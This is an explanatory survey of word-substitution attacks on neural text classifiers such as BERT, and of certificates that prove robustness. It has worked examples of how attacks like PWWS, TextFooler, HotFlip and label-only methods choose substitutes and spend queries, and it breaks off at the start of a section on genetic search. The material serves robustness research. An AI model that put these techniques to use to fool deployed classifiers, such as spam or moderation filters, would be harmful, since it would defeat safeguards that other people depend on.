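# Word-substitution attacks and interval-based certificates for text classifiers

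## Word-substitution attacks and how robustness is scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, a standard test task in research on attacks. Neural networks cannot compute with words directly, so a neural classifier first turns each word into a word vector, a list of numbers (often 300) learned from large amounts of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The network uses these vectors to compute a probability for each label and outputs the most probable label.

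A word-substitution attack tries to make a classifier mislabel a text by replacing some of its words with similar ones. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a collection of one-sentence film reviews: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which flipped the classifier's label, although a human reader finds the same complaint in both versions. The altered text is called an adversarial sentence, and the classifier under attack is called the victim model. Changing a single word can be enough. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports that its classifier correctly labeled a review negative when the writer had "found" a movie worse than another,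 but labeled it positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

Some researchers build attacks, which search for a harmful combination of word replacements. Others build certificates, which prove that no such combination exists, for instance by passing lower and upper limits for every number through the network. Both require an exact definition of which replacements are allowed.

### The perturbation set

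Jia and colleagues state it as follows. Write a sentence x as its words x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. For each position i there is a substitution set S(x, i), which contains the words allowed to replace xᵢ and also xᵢ itself. The perturbation set of x is

B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every i from 1 to n }.

B(x) contains every sentence formed by picking one word from each position's substitution set, independently of the other positions. Each set includes the original word, so B(x) contains the original sentence and sentences that differ from it at any number of positions.

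The size of B(x) is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets. If each of the twelve words in the review above had eight substitutes, there would be nine choices per position and 9¹² sentences, about 282 billion. Film reviews in the IMDB dataset often run to hundreds of words and have far more variants. Jia and colleagues put the median number at 10³¹ and the maximum at 10²⁷¹. Thirty-three words with eight substitutes each are enough to exceed the median, and a machine that classified a billion variants per second would need about 300 trillion years to classify 10³¹ of them.

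Giving all interchangeable words the same vector would stop substitutions from changing a classifier's output, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. A word resembles its neighbour, which resembles another neighbour, and so on, and every word in such a chain would have to share one vector. When Jia and colleagues followed these chains through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which a classifier must tell apart to be of any use for reviews.

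### Where the substitutes come from

Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of substitutes because antonyms occur in similar contexts and so get similar vectors. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) correct for this by adjusting trained vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. They define the distance between two words as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and adjust the vectors to reduce an objective with three terms. The first term penalises antonyms closer than 1, the distance between vectors at right angles. The second penalises any distance between synonyms. The third penalises increases in distance between words that were neighbours in the original space, to preserve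 the information learned from text. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

The last of these shows that the result is only approximate. In another set of vectors, the method left some errors uncorrected. For example, the vectors for "groom" and "bride", and for "dinner" and "breakfast", were still more similar than human annotators judged the words to be.

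In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) chose attack substitutions by taking a word's eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors and dropping any beyond a fixed distance. Jia and colleagues based their substitution sets on this method. Jin and colleagues used the same kind of vectors but allowed up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7, so "counter-fitted neighbours" can refer to different sets.

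A second source is WordNet, a lexical database of English that lists synonyms. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses every WordNet synonym of a word as a candidate. It also replaces names of people, places and organisations, which have no synonyms, with the most frequent name of the same type that does not occur in texts with the true label. The two names may have nothing else in common, and choosing the new name this way pushes the text away from its label.

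The third source is HowNet, which describes the senses of over a hundred thousand English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, the smallest units of meaning. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, allow one word to replace another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. This is a looser test than synonymy. For "pie" in a sentence about a broken pie dish, WordNet has no synonyms, while HowNet has "cheese", "popcorn", "ham", "chocolate" and dozens of other substitutes. These swaps change the sentence's meaning. They may well be harmless for a sentiment classifier, since the sentiment does not depend on what was in the dish, but whether such swaps preserve the right label in general is open to doubt.

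On IMDB, Zang and colleagues counted an average of 3.44 substitutes per word from counter-fitted neighbours filtered by a language model, 3.55 from WordNet and 13.92 from HowNet. The difference compounds with every word. If each of ten words can be kept or replaced, three substitutes per word give about a million variants, and thirteen give about 290 billion. An attack that draws on HowNet therefore has many more chances to succeed, even with the same search method.

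### Further limits on the attacker

*TextAttack* (2020) presents a software framework for such attacks. It divides an attack into a goal (here, a wrong label), a transformation that generates candidate changes, constraints that rule some of them out, and a search method. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) organises its survey around the same four parts. In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), the transformation and constraints together define the attack search space, and the search method only determines how to explore it.

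The constraints vary. Zang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both require a substitute to be the same part of speech as the original, so that a noun replaces a noun. Jin and colleagues also use a second network to turn the original and altered sentences into vectors, and discard the candidate if the vectors are too far apart. Alzantot and colleagues use a language model, a program that estimates how probable a stretch of text is, to keep only the four candidates that best fit the surrounding words. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) applies two other common rules, which forbid changing the same word twice or changing stop words such as "the".

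Many attacks also cap the share of words changed. Alzantot and colleagues set the cap at 20% for film reviews, and Zang and colleagues discard any adversarial sentence with more than 25% of its words changed. The three changes in the twelve-word review above come to exactly 25%. With eight substitutes per word, a cap of three changes leaves 1 + 96 + 4,224 + 112,640 = 116,961 sentences (with zero, one, two and three changes, respectively) out of 282 billion. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) includes the cap in its definition of the perturbation set as R, the maximum number of words that may differ from the original. In its main experiments, R equals the length of the sentence, so the cap has no effect.

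Alzantot and colleagues compute neighbours and language-model scores from the sentence as altered so far, so one change can permit or forbid another, and a word can move step by step away from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues instead compute all substitution sets once, from the original sentence, and allow one replacement per position. B(x) has the product form given above only under these rules, and a proof about all allowed sentences needs a set that stays fixed during the attack.

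### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access to the victim model they assume. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in each word vector would change the output. With score-based access, the attacker sees the probability the model gives to each label, but not its weights. Both Alzantot and colleagues and Jin and colleagues use this setting, which they call black-box. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted label, so when a replacement does not change the label, the attacker cannot tell whether it brought the model closer to changing it.

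An attacker with no access to the victim model can still try a transfer attack, which means finding adversarial sentences for their own model and sending them to the victim. These sentences often fail to fool the victim. Jin and colleagues collected IMDB reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, which processes text through short sliding windows, and gave them to BERT, a larger network pre-trained on general text. BERT classified 90.2% of them correctly.

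When the attacker can run the victim model, an attack's efficiency is usually measured in queries, where one query is one run of the model on one candidate sentence. Against BERT, the attack of Jin and colleagues used an average of 166 queries for one-sentence film reviews and 1,134 for IMDB reviews, both far fewer than 10³¹. A certificate that no sentence in B(x) changes the label holds whatever access the attacker has, even if they know every weight.

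### Four scores and two bounds

The attack success rate is the share of attacked sentences for which the attack finds a version that the model misclassifies. Alzantot and colleagues and Zang and colleagues attack only sentences that the model first classifies correctly, since otherwise its ordinary mistakes would count as successes. Accuracy under attack is the share of sentences that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. Jin and colleagues calculate it over all sampled test sentences, including those that the model misclassified before the attack. On one-sentence film reviews, they report that their attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. Out of 1,000 sentences, that means 860 were correct before the attack and 115 after it, so the attack succeeded on 745 of 860, or 86.6%. Subtracting 11.5 from 100 would give 88.5%, which wrongly counts the 140 sentences that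 BERT had already misclassified as successful attacks.

Robust accuracy is the share of test sentences that the model classifies correctly under every allowed combination of substitutions. Nobody can measure it directly on long texts, because that would mean running the model on every member of B(x), but it lies between two measurable numbers.

An attack gives the upper bound. If it finds a member of B(x) that the model classifies wrongly, the model is not robust on x, and anyone can check the adversarial sentence. If it finds none, the model may still not be robust on x, because the attack tries only a small part of the set. The genetic attack that Jia and colleagues ran keeps 60 candidate sentences at a time and revises them over 40 rounds. Every robust sentence survives the attack, but some that survive may not be robust, so accuracy under attack is never lower than robust accuracy.

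Certified accuracy, the share of test sentences for which correctness under every allowed combination has been proved, supplies the lower one. Here the error runs the other way. The proof methods work with an overestimate of what the model can do on B(x), because the overestimate is cheap to compute and the exact answer is not. If even the overestimate contains no wrong label, the sentence is safe. If it does contain one, the wrong label may come from a real sentence or only from the slack in the calculation. Hence

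certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Take 100 test sentences. The model classifies 81 correctly before any attack and 75 after one, and a certificate covers 70.

| Sentences | What happened | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Wrong before any attack | No, since the unaltered sentence is itself in B(x) |
| 6 | Correct at first, wrong after the attack | No, the attack found a counterexample |
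| 5 | Correct after the attack, but no certificate | Unknown |
| 70 | Certified | Yes |

Robust accuracy is therefore between 70% and 75%, and the attack success rate is 6 out of 81, or 7.4%. The model classifies the remaining five sentences correctly in their original wording, and this attack, with this many queries, found no version that it gets wrong, though a longer search might. There is no reason to use the midpoint, 72.5%, as the robust accuracy, because all five sentences could be robust, or none. A stronger attack might move some of them into the second row of the table, and a tighter proof might move some into the last row.

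Real gaps can be much narrower or much wider than this. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network specifically to be certifiable, and its accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews was 81%. On 1,000 test reviews, its accuracy was 75.0% under the genetic attack and its certified accuracy was 74.2%, which leaves eight reviews undecided. They trained a second network of the same kind with extra copies of the training reviews in which words were randomly substituted. Its accuracy was 35.2% under attack and its certified accuracy was 0.3%, so for about a third of the test reviews, neither the attack nor the certificate showed whether the network was robust.

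The inequality holds only when the attack and the certificate use the same substitution sets. Changing the sets changes robust accuracy, even when the model and test sentences stay the same. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews with their method; when Ye and colleagues ran that method with their own synonym sets, the figure was 79.74%. The two experiments may also differ in other ways, so the increase of about 5.5 points is not evidence of a better classifier. A model can also score well by relying on words that have no substitutes. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the counter-fitted vocabulary from the IMDB reviews, because training for certification would otherwise have strongly favored models that relied on those words.

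A certificate covers only the substitutions in its own perturbation set, so an attack score from a different set cannot refute it. Zang and colleagues report that a particle-swarm search had a 100% success rate on IMDB against a recurrent network with ordinary training. The search moves a group of candidate sentences through the HowNet substitutes. Even if it broke a model certified for counter-fitted substitutes, it might do so by replacing "pie" with "ham", which is not among the counter-fitted neighbours they list for "pie", so the certificate would not cover it. Results carry over only when one perturbation set contains the other. For example, a proof for all combinations of substitutions also covers an attacker who may change only a quarter of the words, but the reverse does not hold.

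## Greedy, gradient-based and label-only attacks

An attacker must choose which words to replace and which substitutes to use, and the effort this takes depends on what the attacker can see. Consider an invented 20-word review: "The plot is thin and the jokes are tired, but the two leads deliver warm performances that nearly save it." Suppose the victim model labels it negative with a probability of 0.90, and the attacker wants a positive label. Ten of the words, such as "the", "but" and "two", are stop words, which most attacks leave alone. With eight substitutes for each of the other ten, there are 9¹⁰ versions of the review, about 3.5 billion.

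### Ranking words with score-based access

With score-based access, the attacker can see that a replacement has lowered the negative score from 0.90 to 0.80, even though the label is still negative. Greedy attacks use these scores to choose one replacement at a time and never undo one, so they need far fewer queries than genetic or particle-swarm searches, which revise a whole group of candidate sentences over many rounds.

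Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), the attack of Ren and colleagues, first measures how much the model depends on each word. The attacker replaces the word wᵢ with a marker for an unknown word and runs the model again. The saliency of wᵢ is the resulting drop in the probability of the true label y:

S(x, wᵢ) = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ unknown).

Next, the attacker puts each WordNet synonym of wᵢ into the original sentence, one at a time, and keeps the one that lowers the probability of y the most. Call that drop ΔPᵢ. The attack gives each word the score

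Hᵢ = ΔPᵢ · exp(S(x, wᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(S(x, wₖ)),

sorts the words by this score, and makes the chosen replacements in that order until the label changes.

In the review, suppose that hiding "tired" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, a saliency of 0.30, while its best synonym, "threadbare", lowers it only to 0.80. Hiding "thin" gives a saliency of only 0.05, but replacing it with "slight" lowers the probability to 0.75. The sum in the formula is the same for both words, so PWWS replaces "thin" first because 0.15 × e^0.05 = 0.158 is larger than the 0.10 × e^0.30 = 0.135 for "tired". Saliencies lie between −1 and 1, and the exponential turns moderate differences between them into small differences in weight, so the order depends mostly on how much the synonyms lower the probability.

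PWWS uses one query for the original sentence and 20 for the saliencies, one for each word. If WordNet has four synonyms for each of the ten content words, testing them takes another 40. The first replacement needs no new query because it has already been tested, and each later one takes one query. An attack that succeeds at the third replacement has therefore used 63 queries, and one that goes through all ten words has used 70. PWWS saves queries by testing each synonym only in the original sentence, so it does not check whether a different synonym for "tired" would work better once "slight" has replaced "thin".

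Ren and colleagues report that PWWS reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing 3.81% of the words. Replacing words in order of saliency alone reduced accuracy to 9.64% but changed 14.38% of the words, and replacing them in reading order reduced it to 10.00% and changed 15.06%. On long reviews, then, a good replacement order mainly reduced the number of changes. PWWS was much less effective against topic classification than against sentiment classification. It reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network that sorted news articles into four categories from 90.56% to 56.72%.

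PWWS also needs a labeled collection of texts from outside the model, which it uses to replace a name with one that is common under other labels. TextAttack's version leaves out this step because it requires the full dataset and the true labels in advance. Two experiments that report results for "PWWS" may therefore have used different substitution sets.

TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, ranks the words by importance once and then tests substitutes in the sentence as altered so far. A word's importance is the drop in the true label's probability when the attacker deletes the word. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the importance also includes the rise in the new label's probability. For example, if deleting "tired" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.55, its importance is 0.35. If the probability fell to 0.40 instead, the predicted label would become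 "positive" and the importance would be 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00.

The attack then takes the content words in order of importance. For each word, it tries the counter-fitted neighbours (at most 50) that pass the part-of-speech and sentence-similarity filters, running the victim model on the sentence with each one substituted. If any change the predicted label, it chooses the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the true label the most, and moves on to the next word.

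For the 20-word review, ranking the words takes 21 queries, including one for the original, and testing 50 candidates for each of ten words would take 500 more. Actual counts are lower because the filters run on the attacker's own computer and the attack usually stops early. On one-sentence film reviews averaging 20 words, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries against BERT. About 145 of these tested substitutes, equivalent to nearly three full lists of 50. The average was 123 queries against a convolutional network and 126 against a recurrent one. The number of queries grows roughly in line with text length. News articles averaging 885 words took 4,403 queries against BERT, about five per word.

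Ranking matters far more when the number of changes is fixed. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on the film reviews was 68.3% after the attack, compared with 11.5% with ranking. Without the similarity check, accuracy fell to 6.2% and the average query count to 131, but the substitutes were worse. In "like a south of the border melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and with "mise" when it was off.

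### Substitutes from a masked language model

Lists of similar words ignore context. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out that such a list may offer "broke" for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". Their attack, BAE, instead takes substitutes from BERT's masked language model, which learned to predict missing words from the text on both sides. BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, masks the most important word, and tests up to 50 of BERT's suggestions for the gap.

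A word that fits the gap can still have the wrong meaning. For example, BERT may suggest "bad" for "good" in "the food was good", so BAE filters suggestions by part of speech and sentence similarity. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem by leaving the word visible when it collects suggestions. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, but a model given the whole sentence tends to suggest words closer to "cat". *BERT-ATTACK* also removes antonyms in sentiment tasks. It gets candidates for every position from one run of the language model on the original sentence. This run does not count as a query because the attacker owns the language model.

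Whether a certificate could cover one of these attacks depends partly on whether the attack's substitution lists stay fixed. BERT-Attack's lists for whole words don't change while the attack runs, so they define a perturbation set of the product form B(x), apart from the sentence-level similarity filter. BAE masks each word in the sentence as altered so far, so an earlier replacement can change the later lists.

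Li and colleagues report that BERT-Attack reduces BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.4% with an average of 454 queries, while TextFooler reduces it to 13.6% with 1,134. The genetic attack reduces it to 45.7% with 6,493 queries, but they tested it on only 50 reviews. On short news items averaging 43 words, BERT-Attack used 213 queries and TextFooler 357. The attacks also use different substitutes, so better search alone does not explain BERT-Attack's lower query counts.

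BAE lowers accuracy more when it can insert words as well as replace them. On one-sentence film reviews, Garg and Ramakrishnan report that BERT's accuracy fell from 85.28% to 44.05% when BAE only replaced words, and to 30.74% under TextFooler. When BAE could replace a word and also insert one next to it, accuracy fell to 19.21%. Insertions change the length of the sentence, so the resulting sentences lie outside B(x), and 19.21% is not an upper bound on robust accuracy against word substitutions.

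### When greedy search is close to the best

Greedy search can miss an adversarial sentence even when one exists. *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2019) proves that finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard for general classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It also gives conditions that limit how far greedy search can fall short of the best combination.

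Let f(S) be the highest output for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in S. Adding a position never lowers f, because the attacker can leave that word as it is. The function f is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that a position adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set containing it:

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y) whenever X ⊆ Y and i is not in Y.

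Suppose the attacker may change m words, and the best choice of m positions raises the output by G. At any point in a greedy search, adding all m of these positions would close the remaining gap to G. With diminishing returns, at least one of them must close at least 1/m of the gap on its own, and greedy search takes a step at least that good. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ · G, which is less than G/e. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. With three changes, it achieves at least 19/27, or about 70%.

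The guarantee applies to the model's output, so the label may still not change. Suppose changing the label requires raising the output by 0.8. If the best three changes would raise it by 1.0, a greedy search may reach only 0.71. The same inequality could also prove robustness. If greedy search raised the output by only 0.5, no three changes could raise it by more than 0.5 × 27/19 = 0.71, so no sentence with three changes would be adversarial. Both conclusions depend on f being submodular for the network in question.

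The first theorem in *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization* covers a simplified convolutional network. Each filter computes one number for every window of neighbouring words, a pooling step keeps the largest number for each filter, and the output is a weighted sum of these largest numbers. The theorem requires that windows do not overlap, the weights in the sum are not negative, and no allowed replacement lowers the number a filter computes. The network must also have no softmax (the final step that turns outputs into probabilities) and no dropout (which switches off random parts of a network).

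These conditions do not guarantee diminishing returns when a window contains two words. Suppose a filter's responses to two windows are 0 and 1, so the pooling step keeps 1, and replacing either word in the first window adds 1 to that window's response. One such replacement leaves the output at 1, but both together raise it to 2, so the second replacement adds more after the first than it would alone. If a replacement in the other window adds 0.1, greedy search makes that one first and ends at 1.1 after two steps. Diminishing returns do hold if every window contains a single word and every word has a single substitute.

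The second theorem covers only recurrent networks that read the words in order and carry a single number from word to word. The weight on that number and the output weight must be positive, and the function applied at each step must rise more and more slowly (or stay level) as its input grows. Later replacements then contribute less, because the function flattens as the total grows. The common ReLU function, which turns negative inputs into zero, does not meet this condition because it is flat at first and then rises. The recurrent network in the paper's experiments carries 512 numbers, so the theorem does not cover it. The guarantee also does not cover PWWS or TextFooler, since both set the order in which they replace words in advance, whereas the theorem assumes a search that compares all remaining positions at every step.

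### Estimating swaps from the gradient

White-box access lets the attacker estimate the effect of many swaps without running the model on each of them. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, do this with the gradient of the loss J, a number that grows as the probability of the true label falls. They designed the method for swapping characters and then applied it to words. *OutFlip* (2021) writes out the word version, in which a swap puts −1 at the old word's place in the vocabulary and +1 at the new word's place. For a network that looks up a vector for each word, the estimate is

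change in J ≈ (vector of new word − vector of old word) · gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of J with respect to the word vector at position i, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

In an example with two-entry vectors, "tired" has the vector (0.2, −0.5) and the gradient at its position is (0.6, 0.4). For "weary", with the vector (0.1, −0.4), the difference is (−0.1, 0.1) and the estimate is −0.06 + 0.04 = −0.02, so the swap should make the model slightly more confident in the true label. For "worn", with the vector (0.5, −0.3), the estimate is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for all positions, which is enough to estimate the effects of all 80 single replacements in the review. A score-based attacker would need 80 queries to test them.

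HotFlip combines several swaps using beam search, which keeps the b most promising partly altered sentences at each step. With b = 10 and three replacements, it needs at most about 30 forward and 30 backward passes. Testing every swap exactly would take on the order of 10 × 3 × 20 × 30,000 = 18 million queries for a sentence with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 words.

The estimate is a linear approximation around the old word's vector, so it can be far off when the new word's vector is some distance away. This can make the attack much weaker. In an experiment by Ren and colleagues on IMDB with WordNet synonyms, an attack that chose substitutes from such gradient estimates reduced a convolutional network's accuracy to 37.43%, while PWWS, which tested every synonym, reduced it to 5.50%. White-box access is still more useful than score-based access, since an attacker with the weights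 can also run the model to check substitutions.

*Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization* describes one way to use both. The attack picks up to five words with the longest gradient vectors, then runs the model on combinations of substitutes for them and keeps the best one. On Yelp reviews with up to 20% of words changed, it succeeded on 55.9% of texts against a convolutional network. With the same sets of similar words, testing one word at a time succeeded on 45.0%, and gradient estimates alone on 9.1%. Changing several words together can find pairs that help only in combination, like the two words in one window above.

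HotFlip had access to every weight in the network but found few adversarial sentences at the word level, because its constraints ruled out most swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the original word and its replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and did not allow changes to stop words. With one or two swaps, they created only 41 adversarial sentences, 2% of the test sentences that the network had classified correctly. One came from changing "good" to "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable".

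### Optimising a distribution over tokens

HotFlip computes a new gradient after each discrete swap. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, instead use ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts continuous numbers in small steps. Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position i, the attack stores one adjustable number for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities πᵢ that sum to one. If each of the review's 20 words were one token and the vocabulary had 30,000 entries, the attacker would adjust 600,000 numbers.

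Gradient descent needs the model's input to change smoothly with the adjustable numbers, which a single token drawn from πᵢ would not do. The attack therefore feeds the model a blend of word vectors. A position that is 70% "tired", 20% "worn" and 10% "fresh" gets 0.7 times the first vector plus 0.2 times the second plus 0.1 times the third. To imitate random draws, the attack adds random Gumbel noise to the adjustable numbers and divides the result by a temperature T before applying the softmax. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the blend is close to the vector of a single real word. This is called the Gumbel-softmax method.

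The attacker then minimises

adversarial loss + λ₁ · (improbability of the text) + λ₂ · (dissimilarity to the original).

The first term reaches zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the true label's by a chosen margin. The second term measures fluency with a language model. The third measures similarity by comparing the two sentences' contextual token vectors, also from a language model. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much fluency and similarity the attacker will give up to get a wrong label. After the optimisation, the attack samples real sentences from the distribution and runs the victim model on each until one gets a wrong label or the attack reaches its sampling limit.

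Guo and colleagues report that their attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on short news items and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. BERT-Attack had reduced it to 10.6% and 11.4% on the same datasets. The gradients are only one possible reason for the difference, because their attack also lets any token replace any other if the two penalty terms stay low enough. Since it has no substitution sets, its results provide little evidence about robustness within a fixed B(x). Its computation is also hard to express in queries, because each step runs the victim model forward and backward and runs the language models too.

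### Working back from a wrong label

The methods for ranking words fail when the attacker sees only the label. Deleting each word of the review in turn would probably return "negative" all 20 times, so the attacker couldn't rank the words. The label is informative only near the point where it changes, so label-only attacks start from a text that is already misclassified and move back towards the original. Maheshwary and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2021.

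The attacker first replaces many words with random members of their substitution sets until the model returns "positive". Suppose this happens on the fourth try, with all ten content words changed. The attacker then restores the original words one at a time. If the label stays positive after restoring "plot", the attacker keeps the original word. If the label returns to negative after restoring "tired", the attacker puts the substitute back. Testing all ten words takes ten queries and might leave three substitutes. Maheshwary and colleagues order the restorations by how much each would increase similarity to the original sentence, which the attacker can compute without querying the model.

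In the last stage, the attack looks for closer substitutes for the words that are still changed and keeps only those that leave the label wrong. Maheshwary and colleagues use a genetic search for this. A single pass over seven other substitutes for each of three words would take 21 queries. The first label, the four random tries and the ten restorations would bring the total for the review to 36. A real attack can take far more, because the random start may need many tries and the final search runs for several rounds.

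The perturbation set determines how many of these steps are necessary. B(x) allows every word to change at once, so the random starting sentence is a valid counterexample to robustness on B(x), and the remaining steps only make it more similar to the original. If the rules allow changes to at most a quarter of the words, the starting sentence does not count, and the attack succeeds only if it reduces the number of changed words in the review to five or fewer.

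An attacker who sees only labels can also use the distribution of Guo and colleagues, optimising it on their own model and then submitting sentences drawn from it to the victim model until one gets a wrong label. Guo and colleagues report that this matches or outperforms earlier attacks that relied on the victim's scores. The attacker can draw a different sentence for each query, whereas a transfer attack with one fixed sentence gets a single try, which usually fails against BERT, as the results for TextFooler's transferred reviews showed.

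### Attacks that change a single word

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) found that many successful attacks change more words than they need to, and that 49.2% of TextFooler's successes against BERT on film reviews changed only one word. The paper also measured the flip capability κ of every word in the vocabulary, which is the share of correctly classified sentences whose label the word can change by replacing one word in the sentence. On the film reviews, 95% of the vocabulary could change the label of at least 12.4% of sentences, and the most harmful 0.1% of words could do so for as many as 49.4%.

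These figures include swaps that change a sentence's meaning, since any word may replace any other. For the film reviews, κ averaged 16.2% over a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, so nearly 5,000 words could each change the label of an average sentence when substituted at some position. The exact measurement took 115 hours on one graphics processor. For a faster estimate, Xu and colleagues mask each position in turn and use the gradient there to estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary. They run the model first on the swaps that seem most likely to change the label, and stop after a long series of failures. This method computes one gradient per position, while HotFlip computes one per sentence, but in their tests it came closer to the exact values in the same computing time.

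The attack by Xu and colleagues takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries them at every position, which gives 1,000 candidate sentences for the 20-word review. It draws candidates from this pool until 50 have changed the label or none are left, then picks one based on its similarity to the original and its fluency. The attacker needs gradients only to prepare the word list, and after that needs only the classifier's label. Xu and colleagues describe an insider who computes the list and leaks it, so one person's white-box access can make attacks easy for many people who see only labels.

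The attack succeeded against BERT on 93.5% of correctly classified film reviews and 82.7% of news items. TextFooler, which could change several words, succeeded on 72.4% and 65.2% in the same experiments. Jin and colleagues' figures imply about 87% for TextFooler on both kinds of text. A likely reason for the gap is that Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the sentence similarity is above 0.8, while TextFooler's news items averaged 0.57 in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

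The gap with HotFlip is even wider. On the same collection of film-review sentences, HotFlip succeeded on 2% with one or two swaps, while the single-word attack succeeded on 82.1%. The victim models and the rules both differ. HotFlip had to replace a word with a close neighbour, while the single-word attack only has to keep the whole sentence similar to the original.

The table lists what each attack needs. The query counts come from different texts and rules, so they show roughly how many queries each attack takes but can't be used to rank the attacks.

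| Attack | Access | Source of substitutes | Search | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS (Ren and colleagues) | Score-based, plus labeled texts for names | WordNet; names common under other labels | Scores all words once, then replaces in order | 61 to 70 for the 20-word review with four synonyms per content word |
| TextFooler (Jin and colleagues) | Score-based | Up to 50 counter-fitted neighbours | Ranks by deletion, then greedy | 166 on average for 20-word reviews against BERT |
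| BERT-Attack (Li and colleagues) | Score-based | Masked language model that sees the word | Ranks by hiding words, then greedy | 213 on average for 43-word news items against BERT |
| BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan) | Score-based | Masked language model with the word hidden; also insertions | Ranks by deletion, then greedy | One per word, then up to 50 per replaced word |
| HotFlip (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | White-box | Words with cosine similarity above 0.8 | Gradient estimates with beam search | About b × r forward and b × r backward passes for beam width b and r swaps |
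| Token distribution (Guo and colleagues) | White-box; label-only when transferred | Whole vocabulary, with penalties | Gradient descent, then random draws | One forward and backward pass per sampled blend, then one query per draw |
| Working back (Maheshwary and colleagues) | Label-only | Synonyms | Random start, restoration, genetic search | 36 for the 20-word review under the assumptions above; often far more |
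| Single word (Xu and colleagues) | White-box to prepare the list, then label-only | 50 words with high flip capability | Random draws over words and positions | At most 1,000 for a 20-word sentence, after preparation |

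## The particle-swarm attack

Greedy attacks such as PWWS and TextFooler work on a single sentence and never undo a replacement, so a good first choice can rule out a better combination. Suppose only two words in a sentence have substitutes. Word a can become a1 or a2, and word b can become b1 or b2. The table gives the probability that a two-label victim model assigns to the target label, the wrong label the attacker wants.

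| | b unchanged | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a unchanged | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| a1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| a2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The label changes when this probability passes 0.50. A greedy search first takes a1, the best single replacement, then adds b1 and stops at 0.40. Starting with b gives the same result, because b1 is the better substitute for b on its own and a1 is then the better one for a. The only adversarial sentence combines a2 with b2. In the original sentence b2 adds 0.02, but once a2 is in place it adds 0.40. When returns diminish, two greedy steps are guaranteed to achieve at least 75% of the best possible gain. Here returns grow, so the guarantee does not apply, and the two steps achieve 0.30 out of 0.50, or 60%.

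An attacker could try all nine versions of this sentence. Long reviews have far too many versions to try, so some attacks keep a population of altered sentences, including ones that look unpromising at first.

### The genetic attack

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues is modelled on natural selection and built from one operation, Perturb, which changes a single word. Perturb picks a position at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and leaving out articles and prepositions. It then runs the victim model on up to four candidate replacements that have passed the distance and language-model filters, and inserts the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

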